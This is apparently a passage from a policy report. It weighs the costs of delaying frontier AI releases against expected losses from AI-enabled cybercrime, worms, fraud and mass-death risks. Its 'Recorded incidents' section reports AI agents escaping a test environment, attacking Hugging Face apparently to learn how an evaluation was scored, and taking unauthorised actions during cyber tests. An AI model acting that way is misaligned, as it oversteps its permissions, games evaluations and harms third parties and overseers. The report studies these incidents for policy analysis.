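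The 30-day column also shows the cost of the longest government assessment that President Trump's June 2026 order invites. But that cost applies only if the developer would otherwise have been ready to release the model when the assessment began. If officials run their tests while the developer is still running its own, the added delay could be close to zero.

These figures could easily be too high. Some of the rise in value must have come from people learning to use the tools, which a late release wouldn't prevent. Nguyen's update also shows value per user falling slightly between March and July 2026. The same calculation for those four months would put the gain from new models at zero, though an influx of casual users may have pulled the average down.

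The figures may also be too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped each person's value at $500 a month, a sum that 12% of respondents refused. They also left out developers' profits and any effect on the pace of scientific discovery, and a survey of individuals would not capture what employers gain when their staff use AI. If the omitted gains were worth twice the consumer gain, a 90-day delay across the industry would cost about $10 billion.

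Companies sometimes delay releases without any law. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), and has now paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Those delays belong in the baseline against which a law's costs are measured. A rule requiring a 30-day wait would not have delayed Mythos's users any further, since they were already waiting four months.

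### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Some proposals would restrict how developers use new models internally. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. That month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

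*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits of this kind among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is absurdly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

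A mandatory wait could block public release, internal use or the training of later versions (annawang, 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*). Amodei's version would block only internal research to make future models more capable. A developer could still sell the new model on the day it was ready, so users would lose out only later, when its successors arrived behind schedule.

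Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

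At the rate of improvement used for the table, keeping every American user 37 days behind would cost about $5.6 billion a year, and keeping them 126 days behind would cost about $19 billion. Those lags would take several generations of models to build up, so the cost would be much smaller at first. But if progress speeds up as much as Amodei fears, each day of lag would cost users more than it does now.

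Slower research might harm customers in a second way. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Once the capability research is finished, customers may be able to use its computing power, so slowing that research also postpones this gain. If customers can use all of it, then in Gan's baseline it is better to take computing power for extra safety research from customers and leave capability research at full speed. If they can use none of it, delay does less harm, and it is better to slow capability research instead.

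### When delay costs lives

The strongest argument that delay would harm people now alive comes from medicine, which the consumer surveys barely cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, but his example shows how a slowdown could mean that some people die before a cure arrives.

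About three million Americans die each year. Suppose a medical treatment that depends on a new model would prevent 1% of those deaths. Postponing the treatment by 30 days would lead to about 2,500 more deaths, a loss of $35 billion at $14.2 million per life. That is about 30 times the consumer loss from a 30-day delay. But the expected loss is the $35 billion multiplied by the chance that a late release postpones the treatment day for day. That chance is probably small, because clinical trials take years and a regulator could let medical researchers use a model before its general release.

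The economist Charles Jones asks in "The AI Dilemma" (2024) how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI. A guide to his paper for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, sets out his simplest model. Society can run an advanced AI that raises consumption by a fixed percentage each year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. It should keep the AI running until:

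**Value of a year of life, in years of consumption = yearly growth ÷ yearly risk**

Surveys put the value of a year of life in the US at about six times yearly consumption per person. If running the AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop running it when that value reaches ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If a person's wellbeing in a year is 6 + ln c, the rule implies running the AI for 40 years and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If it is 7 − 1/c, which never exceeds 7, the rule implies stopping after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, because further consumption would no longer justify the risk to people's lives.

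Longer life changes this result because extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. Take someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and who discounts the future at 1% a year. The discounted value of that life is 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. If AI halved the chance of dying, the value would be 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. This person should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death for the longer life, even with no rise in income. Being rich doesn't weaken the case for accepting, because the person is risking years of life to gain more of them.

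The acceptable risk falls quickly at the discount rates US agencies use. For the same person, it is 12.5% at a 3% rate and about 6% at 7%, which are still large risks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He counts only people who already exist, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Because everyone now alive will otherwise die, he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400. If future years count as much as present ones, developing it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them was below 97%.

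Discounting weakens Bostrom's argument even more than it weakens Jones's, because most of the added years of life are centuries away. In the same example, the acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 30% at a 3% discount rate, and to 6% at a 7% rate. A narrow test would exclude the argument, since a 1,400-year life is as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe.

Some critics reject Bostrom's premise because they find it monstrous to be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive lives out their days happily. They also doubt that any public would want policy made that way. Bostrom answers that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Anyone who limits a cost-benefit test to people now alive has accepted much the same premise, so they can't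 raise this objection.

A better reply is that a safety law doesn't force a choice between superintelligence now and never. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, which is just under 0.2% in 90 days. Suppose superintelligence would end all of those deaths on the day it arrived. A 90-day wait would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction to expect if developers use the wait to find and fix faults, but an idle wait would not achieve it. In many versions of his model, Bostrom himself favours building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

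Longer pauses need bigger safety gains to be worthwhile. The guide to Jones's paper considers a six-month pause before the use of an AI that brings 30% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause cut that risk by a twentieth or a tenth, the change in the discounted value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of about 3.3%. The pause was worthwhile only if people still valued extra consumption fairly highly as they grew richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk.

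### What waiting can teach

Waiting is worth more when harm is irreversible. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and 30 days of testing would have an 80% chance of catching it. If the fault would cause $200 billion of irreversible harm, waiting saves an expected $1.6 billion, more than the $1.1 billion that users lose when the whole industry waits. If the developer could withdraw the model after $5 billion of harm, waiting saves an expected $40 million, and it would be better to release the model and watch it closely.

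The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman formally modeled this problem in 2024. In their model, society learns about a new technology's risks over time and may be unable to undo the damage from misuse, so it does best to adopt the technology gradually. Slower adoption can even be best for a more productive technology, if the possible damage grows with its productivity.

Their conclusion depends on information arriving simply as time passes. Gan cites Joshua Gans's finding that faster adoption is generally better when people learn about a technology by using it. AI developers can test whether a model helps with weapons before anyone outside the laboratory uses it, but some faults appear only when millions of people use it. This favours short waits for specific tests, followed by release in stages. A long wait with no testing plan brings all the losses of delay and teaches developers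 very little.

### The lead over China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that any slowdown would give China the lead. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". If a slowdown gave an authoritarian rival a military advantage, it would harm people alive today, so a near-term assessment should count that harm.

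Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes three assumptions behind this argument. He argues that a lead doesn't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He also argues that safety rules don't slow companies down much, citing research on environmental rules that has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Finally, he argues that racing ahead doesn't make a country safer, because the dangerous abilities it races to build soon spread to its enemies.

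Abiri's second point holds for disclosure duties, which take up almost none of a developer's time. It is less convincing for a licence or a waiting period, because both make the developer wait. His first point also supports both sides of the argument. A lead that will disappear within months is a poor reason to give up safety rules permanently, but a country with a six-month lead would lose half of it in a 90-day delay.

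The cost also depends on what is delayed. If a government holds up only the public release, the developer can keep using its best model for research, and the country's technical lead need not shrink. A limit on internal use doesn't harm current users, but it slows the research that maintains the lead. Suppose losing the lead would cost Americans $1 trillion, and a waiting period made that loss one percentage point more likely. The expected cost would be $10 billion, about three times what users lose in a 90-day delay to one generation of models. The $1 trillion and the one percentage point are both invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

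Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, his plan combines export controls on chips with an agreement under which China would accept testing before release and its own speed limit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the lead is far too short for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an international deal. The US could keep its lead much more easily with a domestic wait of 60 or 90 days, particularly if it also slows China's progress.

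## Expected losses from cyberattacks, fraud and accidents

To weigh these costs against a law's benefits, an analyst needs the expected yearly loss (L) and the share of that loss that the law could affect (s). For the narrow test, most records of past losses come from cybercrime. L should include only the losses that AI adds, because a frontier AI law can't prevent a theft that would have happened without AI.

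### What cybercrime costs now

Estimates of the world's yearly losses from cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) reports a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. A 2018 model from the research institute RAND produced estimates as high as $22.5 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. RAND assumed that every company in an industry loses the same fraction of its revenue as the companies whose attacks were severe enough to be recorded in a database.

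*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, reviews 27 estimates and concludes that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total has three parts, each from a different source.

The first part, about $200 billion in losses to businesses and public bodies, is based on a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. Of these, 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group had a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 per business when averaged over all UK businesses. The estimate triples this to allow for lesser incidents, multiplies it by 1.4 million businesses, and scales it up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world. The tripling is a judgement,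 and the survey's publishers warn against extrapolating from its cost data.

The second part is about $200 billion in losses to individuals. A 2020 survey asked some 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime and found an average loss of $49 per person. The estimate adjusts this for inflation, for crimes outside the survey and for the size of the world economy relative to the US economy. To account for other crimes, it divides by the six kinds' share of individual complaints to the FBI, which was about 30% in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. The listed inputs include the 14% figure, but the published formula uses 30%. With 14%, individual losses would be about $440 billion and the total about $740 billion, still inside the 90% interval.

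The third part is $100 billion of spending on prevention. Market research firms estimate that the world spends around $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. The team assumed that half of this pays for cleaning up after attacks, and excluded that half because the business figure already includes it.

The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, victims' distress, lost trust in online services and harm to national security. It includes money that moves from victims to thieves. Few analysts would count the thieves' gains as a benefit, though strictly the money could be considered a transfer rather than a loss.

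The relevant figure for an American cost-benefit test is the loss to Americans, which is smaller. World output is about 3.8 times US output, so if losses are proportional to output, Americans lose about $130 billion a year.

### Why a 20% rise would be hard to see

A 20% increase in cybercrime would cost the world another $100 billion a year, an amount that some AI companies' safety policies have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that ordinary criminals could cause a rise of that size by working more efficiently, without any new kind of attack. A rise of only 0.2% would add $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53.

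Nobody could reliably detect even the 20% rise in total losses. The 90% interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the increase. Most victims never report their losses, and the mix of crimes changes quickly, as the drop from 30% to 14% shows. Losses are also rising for other reasons. Losses reported to the FBI grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a 20% rise due to AI would be less than one year of recent growth.

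This makes it hard to check whether a law worked. If AI's effect on total losses can't be detected, we also couldn't detect a law that removed a tenth of that effect. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people scam operations employ. A standing panel of specialists would then judge how much AI was adding.

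### What forecasters expect

Surveys of forecasters are another way to estimate how much AI will add to these losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

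For several questions, the institute asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is little more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many respondents expect deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Both median forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. If reported losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031.

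The $24 billion gap between the scenarios is a rough estimate of the losses that faster AI progress would add. It is too low because it includes only reported crimes. If victims report one dollar in ten, the real gap is $240 billion, though people with large losses are probably more likely to report them. But no frontier safety law is meant to turn rapid progress into slow progress, so most of the gap would remain under any of the laws considered here.

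Median forecasts also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists in an earlier tournament were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups were more accurate than the educated public, but both underestimated AI progress.

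### The chance of a major harm event

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by one in four gives a chance of about 15% by 2031, or roughly 3% a year.

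The expected loss also depends on the size of the event, and this question provides almost no information about that. Fifty deaths count as a loss of $710 million, but an event that qualifies on damage alone costs at least $100 billion, about 140 times as much. At a probability of 3% a year, the expected annual loss is $21 million if every event is as small as the definition allows, $3 billion if every event does $100 billion in damage, and more if events are larger.

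Forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These causes don't determine whether the harm would be mainly deaths or economic losses. A faulty signalling system could kill 50 people in a train crash and do little other damage, while a long failure of the payments system might cost $100 billion and kill nobody.

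Another expert panel used a definition of catastrophe with the same flaw. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The panel had 272 people from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Valued in money, a million deaths would be a loss more than 100 times the financial threshold, so the financial threshold is by far the easier one to meet.

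Forecasters disagree about frequency too. In October 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus showed an 80% chance that, before 2032, an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage. It showed a 40% chance of a malfunction that would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion in damage. That 40% is more than twice the 15% implied by the experts' answers in the institute's survey, even though the survey asked about an event with lower thresholds for both deaths and damage.

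### Worms and blackouts

Past losses are a poor guide to events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from experience. It recommends that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism, for instance by estimating their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Two GovAI studies published in July 2026 take a similar approach to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

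In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and destroy or lock up data. The two worst examples, both from 2017, were WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have done about $100 billion in damage with modest changes to its code.

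Both attacks used tools that the US National Security Agency had built and a group of hackers had leaked. Such tools, called "elite exploits" in the study, break into widely used software without the victim clicking on anything, and give the attacker extensive control. Few people can write them, which Halstead and Righetti think is the main reason such worms are rare.

They therefore asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit within three months. They combined estimates of attackers' ability and willingness with a range of possible damages, and found that the expected yearly loss from a first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. In a survey, the median expert's estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's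 rose from 5% to 15%.

These numbers are fragile, partly because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The median expert's answers to a direct question about total worm damage in 2026, assuming no further AI progress, implied $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti find that implausible because past attacks have averaged roughly $1 billion a year. The estimates also assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards, so an analyst still has to multiply them by the probability of that scenario. The scenario has probably become more likely since the survey. The median expert expected AI to reach the necessary skill in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti consider conservative now that Anthropic has built Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities.

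*AI Worms* (Limacher, 2026) reports that, as of 31 July 2026, nobody had documented an AI-driven worm outside a laboratory. But researchers at the University of Toronto had built a prototype that found weaknesses and spread by itself on an isolated network.

An attack on the power grid looks harder. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout of about a week for 100 million people, at $1,000 per person. That would be 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Attackers would have to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets, and the states most able to do this have reason to fear retaliation. According to the study, attacks causing $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier. An older scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, described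 by SecurityBrief UK, puts the loss from a cyberattack on the US grid at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in an extreme version.

A strict narrow test can include computer worms, which have caused losses before, but it would have to leave out the $100 billion blackout because the US has so far avoided any large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

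### Recorded incidents

Most incidents that AI clearly caused have no loss figures, and the best figures available come mostly from incidents that didn't involve AI. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's article for CSIS, gives the amounts for Equifax and Bybit.

| Incident | Loss | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | About $1 billion | None |
| NotPetya worm, 2017 | About $10 billion | None |
| Equifax data breach | At least $1.8 billion, including settlements and security upgrades | None |
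| Bybit cryptocurrency theft, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | No known part |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | No known figure | Large, though people chose the targets |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No known figure | AI agents carried it out |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Thieves hijacked one AI tool |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of harm that AI itself caused. According to the security company ReversingLabs, an OpenAI model under evaluation found an unknown software flaw, escaped from its test environment to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had told them to attack, so the whole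 loss can be attributed to AI. The loss was probably mostly time spent on investigation and repairs.

Weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people or organisations during cyber tests. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These cases are better evidence of how often such behaviour occurs than of what it costs.

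The Binance theft cost far more, but AI played a smaller part. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). The thieves prepared for months and held sham job interviews before they hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only novel element.

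The share of the $6.3 billion that belongs in L depends on what the thieves would have done without the tool. North Korean hackers had already taken $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025, so they might well have found another way in. If, for illustration, the tool raised their chance of success by ten percentage points, the loss due to AI would be about $630 million. Counting the full $6.3 billion would certainly overstate that loss.

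Losses from everyday accidents are even harder to estimate. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists cases in which AI agents wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information or disrupted online services. He argues that many such incidents, each far short of a catastrophe, could together cancel out a large part of AI's benefits. Nobody knows the total loss. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, explain that companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic terms, and that the main incident databases rely partly on crowdsourcing and lack consistent standards.

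### What AI does for defenders

AI also reduces losses by helping defenders find and repair flaws before criminals use them. According to Surnow, Anthropic reports that large technology companies using Mythos found unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 within a month of its release. Most of those flaws would never have led to an expensive attack, but if one in a thousand would have led to a $10 million loss, finding them saved $100 million.

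Finding a flaw does no good until someone fixes it, and defenders have less and less time to fix it. Surnow reports that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations and later to about 200, mostly large ones. Hospitals, small firms and companies abroad may therefore face better-equipped attackers without better defences. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that AI will strengthen American security only if governments and companies act quickly to spread the tools widely and safely.

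L should be the loss after subtracting AI's benefits to defenders. Forecasts of losses reported to the FBI already account for these benefits, at least in principle, because better defences would reduce those losses. An analyst who starts from these forecasts should therefore not subtract the benefits again. Forecasters who expected high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits are slow to change.

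Defensive uses affect which duties make sense. A licence that delays a model's release by 90 days also delays defenders' access to it, and security researchers already complain that the safeguards on public models make them nearly useless for their work. Incident reports and audits don't have this drawback. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about two alternatives to unrestricted release: keeping the model on the developer's own servers with safeguards, and giving vetted defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent thought both would lower the risk of a major worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

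### Which losses the laws reach

Most cybercrime falls outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk, which apply only to large single incidents. The average complaint to the FBI in 2024 involved a loss of about $19,000. The European rules may cover more of it. Their code of practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include a large increase in smaller attacks.

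A more important limit for worms is that California's definition excludes cyberattacks with meaningful human intervention. A hacker who uses a model to write an exploit, builds a worm around it and releases it has intervened at every stage. So the scenario that GovAI estimated at $1 billion to $10 billion a year seems to fall largely outside SB 53, however much damage the worm does. The clause on expert-level help doesn't apply either, because it covers only weapons of mass destruction. People directed the Binance theft, so it wouldn't qualify even though it was large enough. The Hugging Face agents acted without human direction but did far less than $1 billion in damage.

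Many criminals also don't need a frontier model. Older models can write persuasive scam messages, and so can open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* notes that the Toronto researchers built even their worm with open-weight models. A covered developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, and many open-weight developers are too small or too far away for the laws to bind them.

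The newest models do matter for advanced hacking skills, and safeguards mostly delay criminals' access to those skills. Suppose freely available AI that can write exploits would add $4 billion a year to worldwide losses from worms, and open-weight models gain this ability six months after the leading closed models. Preventing criminals from using it during those six months would avoid $2 billion in losses, about $500 million of it for Americans. This gain occurs only once for each new skill, and most of it shouldn't be credited to the law if developers would have restricted access anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

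Other laws already address part of the remaining harm. For example, government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect customers' data, and Equifax settled a similar case. People harmed by a chatbot's bad advice can bring ordinary negligence or product-liability claims. The benefits of a frontier AI law therefore include only preventing harm that would have occurred despite these other laws.

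The laws can still reduce smaller crimes as a by-product. A developer that monitors its users for signs of a catastrophic attack will also catch some ordinary hackers, and better containment of agents under test would help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. No one has measured this effect, so the table, which is the author's synthesis, gives a wide range. All amounts are yearly losses to Americans.

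| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that AI adds to ordinary cybercrime and fraud | $2.6 billion | $13 billion | $65 billion |
| Share of it within the laws' reach | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected loss from single large events | $21 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| Share of it within the laws' reach | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Total within reach** | **$28 million** | **$740 million** | **$15 billion** |

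The first row assumes that AI adds 2%, 10% or 50% to the $130 billion that cybercrime costs Americans. The 50% figure is close to the gap between the survey's slow and rapid scenarios, and the other two are guesses. The middle share of 5% assumes that half of AI-enabled crime depends on covered developers' current models, and that precautions against catastrophe affect a tenth of that half. In the low case, only a tenth of AI-enabled crime depends on those models. In the high case, half still depends on them, but the precautions affect two-fifths of that half.

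For single large events, the table uses the 3% yearly chance from the experts' forecasts. The loss is 50 deaths in the low case, $10 billion in the middle case (as much as NotPetya) and $100 billion in the high case, and Americans bear all of it. The share of these losses that the laws could affect is uncertain, because an error in a power station or a weapon may come from specialised software rather than a frontier model. The $100 billion event has no precedent and belongs only in a test of a wide range of assumptions, but the high total would still be about $13 billion without it.

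In all three cases, ordinary crime accounts for most of the losses the laws could affect. If only near-term costs and benefits count, the American laws' benefit therefore depends mainly on side effects that legislators were not aiming for. The high total is more than 500 times the low one, and much of that gap comes from not knowing which models criminals use. Police and security firms could narrow it by recording the model whenever they find that AI helped with a crime.

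## Risks of mass death, counting only people now alive

The wide test adds disasters that have never happened, so analysts have to use forecasts instead of records. They still multiply the cut in the yearly chance of a disaster by the number of deaths and the value of a statistical life. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $14.2 million per life, a disaster that killed them all would be a loss of $4.8 quadrillion. Cutting the yearly chance of that disaster by one in a million would be worth $4.8 billion a year. Regulators already set the value of a statistical life, so most of the dispute is about the probabilities.

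### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

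Ord's figure for AI fits this definition poorly because it covers any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which could include a loss of control to AI that leaves most people alive.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions for the US government, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. The listed items cost $320 billion over ten years, but they assume a total of $400 billion to be conservative.

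| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the ten-year risk of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death, if 5 billion of 9 billion people would die | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% | $646 billion |
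| Part of that value for Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

The last step uses an estimate that people alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved, with the rest going to children born during the decade. So the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only people alive in 2025 count.

Several inputs are deliberately conservative. The $7 million per life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, and the calculation puts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. At the current $14.2 million per life, the benefit to Americans alive in 2025 would be about $1.05 trillion.

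The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but that would require removing more than a quarter of the risk. Counting only people alive in 2025, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if the true effect were a little smaller than their cautious estimate of 0.1 points.

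The calculation also provides little evidence about AI laws in particular, because most of the package deals with pandemics and nuclear war. At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI, and that money would pay for research rather than for legal duties on developers. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would break even if it cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

The pandemic measures have a second justification that AI measures lack. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the US $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. That argument could pass a narrow test because it relies on a disaster that has already happened.

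### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. In his model, one person stands for the whole of society and splits each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a set number of years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and more spending makes survival more likely. The person cares only about their own future. They should keep spending until the last dollar's gain in safety is worth no more than the consumption they give up, which leads to this condition:

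**s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life**

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

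Jones then solves a fuller version. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP.

In a third of the simulations, though, the best amount to spend is zero. This happens when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount is zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk instead of half.

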